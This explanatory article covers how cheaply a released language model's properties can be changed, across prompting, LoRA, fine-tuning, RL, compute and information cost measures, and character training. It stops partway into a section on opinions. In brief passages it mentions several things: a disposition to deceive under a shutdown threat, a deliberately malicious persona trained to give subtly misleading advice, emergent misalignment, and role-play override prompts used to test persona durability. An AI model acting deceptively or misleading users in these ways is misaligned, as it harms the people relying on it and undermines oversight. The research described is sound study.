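# Which properties of a released language model are cheap to change, and which are costly

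## What can be changed in a released model, and by whom?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The organisation that trains the model, its developer, spends heavily on training and then releases the model, either as files for anyone to download or as a service over the internet. Other people (downstream actors) then adapt it. A bank may want a model that knows its products, and a games studio may want one that is rude. These changes differ enormously in cost. A short training run can change a model's tone or its tendency to refuse certain requests, while adding a large body of new knowledge, or making the model dependable over hours of work, can take computing on the scale of the original training. What a particular person can change depends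 on how the model acquired the property and how much of the model that person can access.

### Weights and training stages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which multiply it by large tables of numbers, or matrices. The entries in those tables are the model's weights, or parameters, which IBM describes as the numerical settings that a model learns during training. Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights in 66 layers and uses 41 billion of them for any one token, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The code that does the multiplying is comparatively short and similar across models. Almost everything particular to a model is in its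 weights, so making a lasting change to the model means altering some weights or adding new ones.

Developers set the weights in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens and an optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The procedure does this by lowering the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). A model can only give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" if its weights hold that fact in some form, and training likewise favours weights that capture other facts and phrases that recur in the data. Inkling's training data came to 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights.

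A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers train it to answer in later, smaller stages called post-training. These usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller set of example conversations. Raschka, who writes on the architecture of language models, notes that Inkling's post-training began this way, on synthetic examples. Thinking Machines generated some of its data with other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Reinforcement learning (RL) typically follows. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely.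 For a successor model, Inkling 2 Small, the company ran RL on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

As a rule of thumb, a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, because the later datasets are too small to add much. Its persona comes from post-training. The pretrained model can continue a text in almost any voice, and the developer's examples make one of those voices the default. Refusals also come from post-training, through examples of declining harmful requests. Reasoning comes from both stages. Pretraining on mathematics, code and argument provides the individual steps, and RL trains the model to combine them at length and check them. Researchers disagree about how much RL adds beyond what the pretrained model could already do.

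One important exception to the rule comes from developers filtering the training data. Thinking Machines Lab lists safety among the purposes of its filtering, though it gives no detail. A model may therefore fail to help with a dangerous request because post-training taught it to decline, or because the relevant material was never in its training data. Getting the model to help would take very different amounts of work in the two cases.

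### The means of change

The easiest ways to change what a model does don't alter its weights. Anyone who can send text to a model can put standing instructions ahead of the user's text (a system prompt), add worked examples, or have a search program look up relevant documents and paste them in, and can see the result at once. Many services also expose settings, such as the "reasoning effort" value that Inkling accepts with each request, which ranges from none to maximum. Added text affects the model only while it is present, and the model must process it again in each new conversation unless the provider stores the intermediate results. The amount that can be added is limited by the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Inkling's is about a million tokens.

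Fine-tuning, any further training of an existing model on new examples or rewards, makes the change lasting. The cheap form trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leaves the original weights frozen. The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Training adjusts only A and B. The number 16 is the rank, which the downstream actor chooses. At that rank the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters for this matrix, against 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 in W itself, or one for every 128.

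LoRA is less flexible than full fine-tuning. For every input, the correction that BA adds to the layer's output is a mixture of the same 16 directions, whereas an unrestricted change to W could move the output in any of 4,096. Sixteen seem to be enough for many purposes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation says that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in many important uses, especially RL, though the company sells a service that offers only LoRA. In practice, the software also multiplies BA by a constant, alpha divided by the rank, which sets how strongly the adapter affects the output. After training, the user can keep the adapter as a separate file or add it to W permanently, which produces a model with an ordinary structure and no separate LoRA components. Thinking Machines Lab supplies a tool for adding it to W.

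An adapter fits only the exact weights it was trained on. Pan, in *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain*, compares it to a private patch on someone else's software, because when the developer releases a new version, the old adapter no longer applies and its owner has to train again, which requires having kept the data.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, and the main difficulty is memory. Just running Inkling at its full 16-bit precision takes about 2 terabytes of memory, spread across eight Nvidia B300 processors or sixteen H200s. Training every weight takes several times as much, because it also stores a gradient and usually two running averages for each weight. The result is another complete model of the same size.

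With reinforcement learning (RL), the downstream actor supplies a task and a way of scoring it, but no example answers. Much of the computing then goes into generating attempts, many of which fail. Hugging Face tried this on Inkling for its launch article, using a method that trains the model both on its own actions and on predicting how the software environment will respond. It used an adapter, so RL doesn't always take more effort than full fine-tuning. A downstream actor can choose which parameters to train separately from what kind of signal to train them with, and can combine a small adapter with an elaborate RL environment, or full fine-tuning with a few hundred examples.

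Continued pretraining trains the model further with the first stage's objective on large amounts of new raw text, such as a nation's case law or a language that the original data barely covered. People use it mainly to add knowledge. The heaviest intervention adds new components to the model. Inkling can process images and sound because small modules convert patches of a picture and slices of audio into the same kind of number lists that its layers use for words, and because its developer trained the whole model on text, images and audio together. To add image input to a text-only model, a developer has to attach such a module and train it until the existing layers can use its output.

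People who hold the weights can also edit them without training. Volunteers and small companies routinely round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper machines. The company Unsloth rounded Inkling's weights to about one bit each in parts of the model, with some loss of accuracy.

### Downloaded weights

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so every means of change above is available to anyone with the hardware and the skill. Thinking Machines Lab built Inkling for this use, and its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), says the company published the full weights to let people "make it their own". As Willison (2026) pointed out in *Inkling*, the company acknowledged that stronger models existed and recommended this one as a base for customisation. Hardware is a real limit for a model of Inkling's size, but not for every open-weight model.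 In November 2026 the same company published Inkling 2 Mini, which takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to the Russian news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026).

On paper, the developer can take back some permissions after release. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence whose terms make the copyright grant irrevocable. The company also published a *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the weights "and any modified version". The policy forbids users from removing the model's protective measures and lets the company change the conditions at any time, with continued use counting as consent. It is doubtful that the two documents are compatible. A user on Hugging Face argued that the company should either state openly that extra terms apply or stop describing the licence as Apache 2.0. Another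 user, xlr8harder, posted a full copy, *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, under the Apache licence alone.

That copy had only 25 downloads in the month its page recorded, so it hardly matters for distribution, but it shows the limits of Thinking Machines Lab's control. The lab could delete its own files, stop serving the model and sue a user it caught breaking the policy, but it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's disk or find out what the owner has done to it.

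### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

A provider can also let customers train a model that stays on the provider's computers. Thinking Machines Lab does this through a service called Tinker. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and contains the data, the training loop and the measure of error. Tinker carries out each training step on its own processors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company earns its revenue from Tinker and does not aim to make money from Inkling itself, which explains why it gives the model away.

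According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights*, Tinker customers can download their adapter's weights and configuration file. They can combine these with Inkling and run the adapted model elsewhere, but only because Inkling's own weights are public. The company can refuse further training jobs or close an account, but it cannot take back an adapter that a customer has downloaded. When Inkling 2 Small came out in November 2026, the company first offered it through Tinker with closed weights and planned to publish them a week later, after outside safety tests. Until the weights are public in such a case, customers cannot run their adapters elsewhere, and the developer can still withdraw both the base model and the adapted versions.

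OpenAI ran a hosted service on stricter terms. Customers could train versions of some of its models, but the resulting weights stayed on its servers. In May 2026 it began "winding down" fine-tuning, according to a notice that a customer quoted on the company's forum in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. OpenAI's developer documentation confirms the timetable. From 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From 2 July, the same restriction applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to create training jobs on 6 January 2027. According to Pan, the company's reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough for prompting to do most of what fine-tuning used to do, more cheaply.

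Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions, so a customer who trains one in the last permitted days can use it for little more than a week. OpenAI announced that date on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. Some customers lost their models sooner. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026. According to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, by May o4-mini was the only model that OpenAI still let customers fine-tune with reinforcement learning. If so, that kind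 of fine-tuning ended in practice more than two months before the official date.

When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers who paid to fine-tune it lose their version unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity past the shutdown date, which OpenAI says is possible in some cases. They keep their training data and can use it to fine-tune another model.

### Prompting alone

Most users of the strongest commercial models can only send and receive text. Thinking Machines Lab imposes the same limit on the proprietary models it offers researchers for free. Under its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), users may build products on these models but may not train, fine-tune or download them. The company may monitor what users send, change how the service works, and withdraw any model or any user's access at any time without notice.

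The developer of a hosted model can revoke access to everything except text already exchanged. The developer can also change the model while people are using it, by replacing the weights or adding a filter, and a customer whose prompt stops working may be unable to tell which change was responsible. The customer keeps the prompt and its supporting documents and can try them on another model immediately, though the prompt often needs rewriting.

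## How is the cost of a change measured?

The cost of changing a property depends on how far it has to move. Adding a few hundred bytes of code and text can take a pretrained model from failing most grade-school arithmetic problems to solving seven in ten, but raising its score a few more points can require hundreds of times as much information. A cost curve plots the level a property reaches against the data, computing or information used to change it, and calling a property cheap to change describes one point on that curve.

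*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured such a curve. The researchers fine-tuned only a few randomly chosen parameters in each model and recorded how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fit the results across tasks and model families. Full fine-tuning defines the 100% mark, so the curve doesn't show how many parameters it would take to do better than that.

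The curve also depends on the starting model. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 substantially improved reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. All three became better at predicting held-out text, so measuring only prediction would have missed this difference.

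Researchers should also report what else got worse. Training on one kind of data can weaken abilities that the data doesn't use, so researchers test the model on unrelated material before and after. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues did this with a model that predicts the building blocks of proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Further training on viral proteins lowered the model's average error (the mean of −log p) on those proteins by about 0.4 and raised its error on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026.

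### From examples to dollars

The simplest measure of a change is the number of training examples it takes, but one example may be a single word and another a 10,000-token solution to a mathematics problem. Counting tokens accounts for this difference in length, but not for the size of the model. Processing a token takes about nine times as much computation in a model with 70 billion parameters as in one with 8 billion. Counting floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition, accounts for both the number of tokens and the size of the model.

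A short derivation gives the computing for a training run. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change. At every layer this takes two more rounds of matrix multiplication, one to pass the error signal to the layer below and one to find the adjustment to the layer's own weights, at 2 operations per weight each. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is

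training computing ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, N is the number it uses. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines on AI models give a figure of 7.5 × 10²² operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and 6 × N × D gives the same figure.

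Converting operations into dollars requires a processor's speed and price. The H100, an Nvidia processor that many developers train on, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to Nvidia. Real training runs reach only part of that peak because the processors spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Maiwald and colleagues assume that training reaches 34% of the peak, a little below the 38 to 43% they cite for Meta's Llama 3 models, and that an H100 rents for $4 an hour. At that speed and price, an H100 does about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, or 3 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. The costs for a model with 8 billion parameters are as follows.

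| Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 | about $2 |
| 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 4,000 | about $16,000 |
| 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 595,000 | about $2.4 million |

Ten million tokens is enough for 20,000 example conversations of 500 tokens each, a decent-sized fine-tuning set. A hundred billion is enough for a large continued-pretraining run. Fifteen trillion is roughly what Meta used to pretrain its own 8-billion-parameter model, according to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model page. The page also gives the actual computing time, 1.46 million H100-hours. That is about two and a half times the estimate in the table and would cost 5.8 million dollars at the same hourly price.

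Part of that difference comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The formula 6 × N × D leaves out this work, which grows with the length of the text. NVIDIA puts Llama 3.1 8B at 4.74 × 10¹⁴ operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about a fifth more than the formula gives. The rest of the difference must come from lower utilisation or from work outside the main run, but Meta gives no breakdown. An error of a factor of two or three hardly affects a comparison between two dollars and two million dollars, though it would matter to someone planning a budget.

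European regulators also use computing to judge how large a change is. A downstream actor takes on a provider's legal duties when its modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, reaching that threshold would take training on about 5 trillion tokens and cost around 800,000 dollars. The two-dollar run is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000, regardless of how much it changes the model's behaviour.

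### What the formula leaves out

The largest cost left out of an estimate is often the data. If a company paid people 5 dollars for each of those 20,000 conversations, it would spend 100,000 dollars on text and 2 dollars on computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that under 80 dollars of computing restores what filtering removed from their models, but they leave out the cost of finding and curating data. They consider this omission reasonable for protein sequences, which are mostly public, and warn that it may not be for other kinds of data.

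The formula also covers only one successful run, but people try several learning rates and data mixtures and discard most of the results. Twenty attempts at the smallest run in the table cost about 32 dollars, and twenty at the middle one cost more than 300,000 dollars. Testing each attempt adds to the cost, because the model has to generate answers and a person or another model has to grade them. Evaluating a small fine-tune can easily cost more than training it.

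With RL, the size of the dataset is a poor guide to the cost of training. Suppose a downstream actor has 10,000 tasks with 200-token descriptions, or 2 million tokens in all. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once would cost about 30 cents. In RL, the model might make 16 attempts at each task and write 5,000 tokens per attempt, which comes to 800 million tokens. Generating them takes about 2 × N × D operations and training on them another 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. At the same utilisation, this would cost about 170 dollars in total. The real figure would probably be higher, because generating tokens one after another tends to leave the processors underused. Running the programs that score the attempts also costs extra.

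Memory is a separate constraint. Full fine-tuning at common settings takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for 8 billion weights, which is more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Training an adapter avoids most of this memory use because it needs gradients and running averages only for the adapter's own small matrices. It saves much less computation because the error signal still has to pass through all the frozen layers, so it takes around 4 operations per weight and token instead of 6.

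Training even an adapter requires expensive hardware when the model is very large. By the formula, the arithmetic for a 10-million-token run on Inkling costs about 8 dollars, because only 41 billion of its weights are used for each token. But all the frozen weights must still be held in memory, so training the adapter takes roughly 2 terabytes, the same as running the model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

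In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used compute to measure both the benefit and the cost of changes made after pretraining. They took a model trained with an amount of compute C, applied an improvement such as fine-tuning or a better prompt, and recorded its new score on a test. They then estimated C′, the training compute an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

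Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain from Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, by comparing it with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so they put the gain at more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training. Most of the improvements they surveyed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used for pretraining, sometimes less than 0.01%. At the 50 million dollars they cite for training GPT-4, those shares come to 500,000 and 5,000 dollars.

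Some improvements moved the cost from training to use. Asking a model to reason step by step needed no training and had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, but made each answer about ten times as expensive. Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem had a gain of more than 26, but made each answer 200 times as expensive.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, left out labour costs, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The unit can also give very large values when extra pretraining does little to improve a property. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. The large gain mainly reflects how inefficient it is to teach a model to follow instructions through more pretraining on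 internet text.

### Information in bits

Compute measures the work that goes into training a model, but a model can process a billion tokens and learn almost nothing from them. Other researchers instead measure the information the model takes in, using bits, a unit that follows from the quantity training minimises. If a model assigns the correct answer probability p, then −log₂ p is the number of bits needed to specify that answer to the model. An answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore give it little information, however many tokens they contain.

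Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measure of a whole training run. They record the model's loss on each example just before training on it, add these up over all n examples, and subtract what n new examples would cost the finished model:

excess description length = (sum of losses before each update) − n × (final loss on new examples)

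Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples. It needs 8 bits to encode each of the first 10 and 2 bits for each of the other 990, for a total of 2,060 bits. After training, it still needs 2 bits for each new example, so 1,000 new examples would take 2,000 bits. The difference of 60 bits is the information the model has absorbed that helps it with new examples. If the labels were random, the difference would be close to zero, because memorising them would not help with new examples.

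The measure helps to distinguish elicitation from acquisition. In elicitation, fine-tuning brings out an ability that pretraining had already put in the weights. In acquisition, which these papers call teaching, the model learns something its weights did not contain. In either case, a model may fail a test before fine-tuning and pass it afterwards, so test scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart, as Donoway and colleagues point out. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach a large share of its best score.

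Excess description length is measured for a single training run with a particular method, and a different method can give a different number. The new examples used to calculate it come from the same source as the training data, so it would not reflect damage to other abilities.

### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on a training method, the length of the shortest program of any kind that gets a model to a given level of performance. The paper aimed to settle an argument about the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects the format of its answers. Supporters cite successful fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples. Nathan Lambert, a post-training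 researcher, agreed in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that a few samples can change a model substantially, but objected that what post-training can achieve is "far from 'superficial'". The two sides had not agreed on what "knowledge" and "superficial" meant, or on how well the adapted model had to perform.

The definition that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose includes the level of performance. A task T consists of a range of inputs, such as arithmetic problems, and a rule for scoring answers. A program P may read the model's weights, written θ, and its score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at level d, given the weights, is

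C(T at level d | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest P that, with access to θ, scores at least d on T

A program that solved word problems without the weights would have to include its own means of interpreting English, so it would presumably be very long. A program that could use the weights might need only a line of instructions. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the weights hold about the task. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many practical tasks are complex without the model but simple with it.

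No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in Python, without counting the code of standard libraries, in three ways:

- A data program contains a few training examples, which the model's own predictions help to compress. The program unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
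- A parametric program contains a finished adapter. Each adapter weight takes 16 bits, or fewer with a variant of LoRA that also learns how precisely to store each matrix. An ordinary rank-16 adapter for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix already takes about 2 million bits.
- An inference-control program leaves the weights alone and contains a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

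The experiments used pretrained versions of three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Much of that length was ordinary code, since the Python script for a prompting program takes about 3,700 bits alone. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

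Raising the same Olmo3-32B's GSM8K score by another 6 points, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one small photograph. That is about 275 times as much information as the earlier score required, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Prompts did best at the shortest lengths, small training sets at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. These results give both sides of the argument some support. Most of the improvement on these tasks took very little information, but the best scores took much more, and there were some scores that no program the researchers tried could reach.

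The developer's own post-training changes the curve again. Starting from the pretrained Olmo3-7B, reaching the best score took about 5 million bits on GSM8K and about 25 million on IFEval, a test of following simple formatting rules. Starting from the post-trained version, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to either score. Post-training had therefore cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval. It also raised the best available scores. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K.

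These numbers are all upper limits, and some are probably far too high. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, about the size of the entire model. The training set is only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should, in principle, produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. If the limit is looser for the pretrained model than for the post-trained one, the effect of post-training looks larger than it is.

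A more serious problem is that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. The models may have needed so little further information because their developers had already trained them for those tests, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this as a partial explanation. To separate out this effect, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another and explains why. They published the curves for these tasks but gave no figure for the reduction. The factors of 500 and 2,500 therefore apply to tasks that the developers had prepared for, and a downstream actor with an unusual task may not see reductions that large.

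Program length also leaves out the computation used to find the program, so a change that takes few bits to write down can still take many hours of H100 time to find. The parametric programs for GSM8K came from training on a full set of 395,000 examples, and the data programs came from trying subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples at two learning rates each.

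## How cheaply can style and persona be changed?

A model's behavior includes its format and tone, character, opinions and dispositions. Format and tone are the layout, length and manner of its answers. Character is a set of traits that stays the same across topics, even when a user tries to talk the model out of it. Opinions are the positions the model takes on contested subjects. Dispositions are deeper tendencies that show under pressure, such as a threat to shut the model down. One example is a tendency to deceive people when doing so would serve some goal.

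Format and tone are easy to change, and so is character, at least in small models. A modest fine-tuning run can also shift a model's opinions on the questions researchers test, though the old opinions may survive elsewhere. It is unclear how hard dispositions are to change, partly because they are hard to measure.

### Format and tone

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a usable assistant, which they called LIMA. They took this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The same year, Lin and colleagues got similar behaviour without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a few worked examples before the user's question, and the pretrained model continues in the same style. A single training pass over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each costs about 8 cents in computing for an 8-billion-parameter model, at 4 dollars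 per H100-hour.

A developer's full post-training does more than select an output format. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that the gains from post-training keep growing with the amount of data. Its own experiments suggest that post-training leaves a model's internal representation of a text largely intact but changes how the model uses that representation to answer a question. This change involved weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the model's judgements.

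Fine-tuning can fail to change even a small formatting habit. A researcher fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 2,000 examples from the TinyGSM dataset to solve arithmetic word problems by writing short Python programs. The model solved the problems but began its programs with a docstring, explanatory text that only repeated the question. The researcher deleted all docstrings and comments from the training data and trained again, but the model still wrote docstrings, presumably because it had learned to do so in pretraining.

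A likely reason is that the researcher chose the training settings in the standard way, by taking those with the lowest average loss on held-out examples. Whether a program opens with a docstring depends on about one token. Suppose the model gives the docstring a probability of 60% and the correct token 40%. The loss on that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, which adds only 0.009 to the average over a 100-token program. But a model that always picks the most likely token would write a docstring every time. Settings chosen specifically to eliminate docstrings worked, although they didn't give the lowest loss. The fix took little extra computing, but someone had to look at the model's output and notice the problem.

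### A consistent character

A one-line system prompt can make a model sarcastic, but the sarcasm often disappears when a user asks the model to stop pretending. Commercial developers make traits more stable with further training, called character training, but have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open implementation in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 personas, including poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones, into post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

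The work begins with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's list, for example, includes a willingness to tease users gently and joke about its own imperfections.

Next comes distillation, which copies behaviour from one model to another. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution as a system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The model in training answers the same questions without the constitution. The questions come from LIMA's dataset and from a new list that targets each statement in the constitution. Each pair of answers becomes an example for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Let Δ(y) be the change in the log probability of answer y since training began. For each pair, DPO minimises

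−log σ(β × [Δ(in-character answer) − Δ(ordinary answer)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the gap between the two changes widens. Since DPO can widen the gap while making both answers less probable, Maiya and colleagues added a term that rewards the in-character answer directly, and another that keeps the model close to its starting point.

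In the last stage, introspection, the model writes its own training data. It gives 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts about itself, one of which asks for a long encyclopedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. It also generates 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts teaches the model details of the character that are not in the constitution. Both training stages use rank-64 adapters. If transcripts average 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the introspection training costs under 3 dollars of computing for Llama 3.1 8B, not counting the cost of generating the text.

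To test how durable the personas were, the researchers asked the models 500 new questions with added instructions, such as telling them to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a small classifier to identify the persona from each answer. Personas created with a system prompt often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state as it runs, preserved the persona much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained characters were the easiest to identify on average.

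In a harder test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the fine-tuned model then responded to "Tell me more". The table below gives the classifier's F1 score on that second answer, where 1 means it identified every persona correctly. The last two columns show how often a judge model rated the fully trained model's answers as more coherent than those from prompting or steering.

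| Model | F1, distillation only | F1, with introspection | More coherent than prompting | More coherent than steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% | 82.1% |

The coherence figures may be biased because GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, and it may have scored text like its own more highly. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based evaluations could be circular. The attacks also came only through text, so they show that a trained character persists when users attack it, but not that it would persist if a downstream actor ran the same cheap procedure with a different constitution.

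Changing the persona mostly did little damage to the models' other abilities. The main exception was the malicious persona, which lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%. That drop may be intentional, since the persona's constitution calls for subtly misleading advice. But the loving persona also lowered Qwen's score by about 7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so the paper's claim of no degradation is a little too strong.

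A new character can also appear outside the kind of conversation used to train it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when all of a model's weights were fine-tuned, how often a persona appeared on prompts like the training data was often a good predictor of how often it appeared on other prompts. Unsafe personas spread more readily when training changed only the early layers. This spread is related to emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave more broadly.

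### Persona vectors

Someone who can run the weights can also adjust a trait without training. For each token, every layer of the model adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that character traits correspond to directions in this list, which they called persona vectors. The method requires only a plain-language description of the trait, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training.

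To find the vector for flattery, software turns the description into one set of instructions that encourage flattery and another that discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both, and the software records the internal numbers, or activations, at a chosen layer. The persona vector is

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose the activations had only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) in flattering answers and (2, 1, 1) in plain ones. Subtracting the second average from the first would give the vector (0, 4, 0). The numbers related to topic and grammar are about the same in both sets, so they largely cancel out.

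To shift the trait, the software adds α × v to the residual stream while the model generates its answer. A positive α strengthens flattery and a negative one suppresses it. To monitor the trait, the software measures how far the current activations point along v as a single number. Researchers can track this number during fine-tuning, and a steady rise would indicate that the data is making the model more flattering. Researchers later extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales, and combined them to control several traits together.

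Steering takes no training and is easy to reverse, but it requires access to the model's activations, which text-only services don't provide. It also becomes less reliable as the steering strength α grows. Chen and colleagues found that models scored lower on general tests when steered more strongly, and some of the steered answers in *Open Character Training* turned into long strings of capitals and hyphens.

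A model's default persona can also shift without anyone altering the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) linked the ordinary assistant persona to a single direction in the model's activations and found the model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting could push the model away from the assistant end, and some natural conversations did so unintentionally. But post-training can make a model less responsive to assigned personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that RL on problems with checkable answers made performance more consistent across personas, but could also make the model worse at staying in character. A model trained heavily on mathematics may therefore be a worse starting point for a studio that wants it to play game characters.

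### Opinions

The best-known attempt to change a released model's opinions involved R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 avoided questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, or answered them with the government's position. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776.

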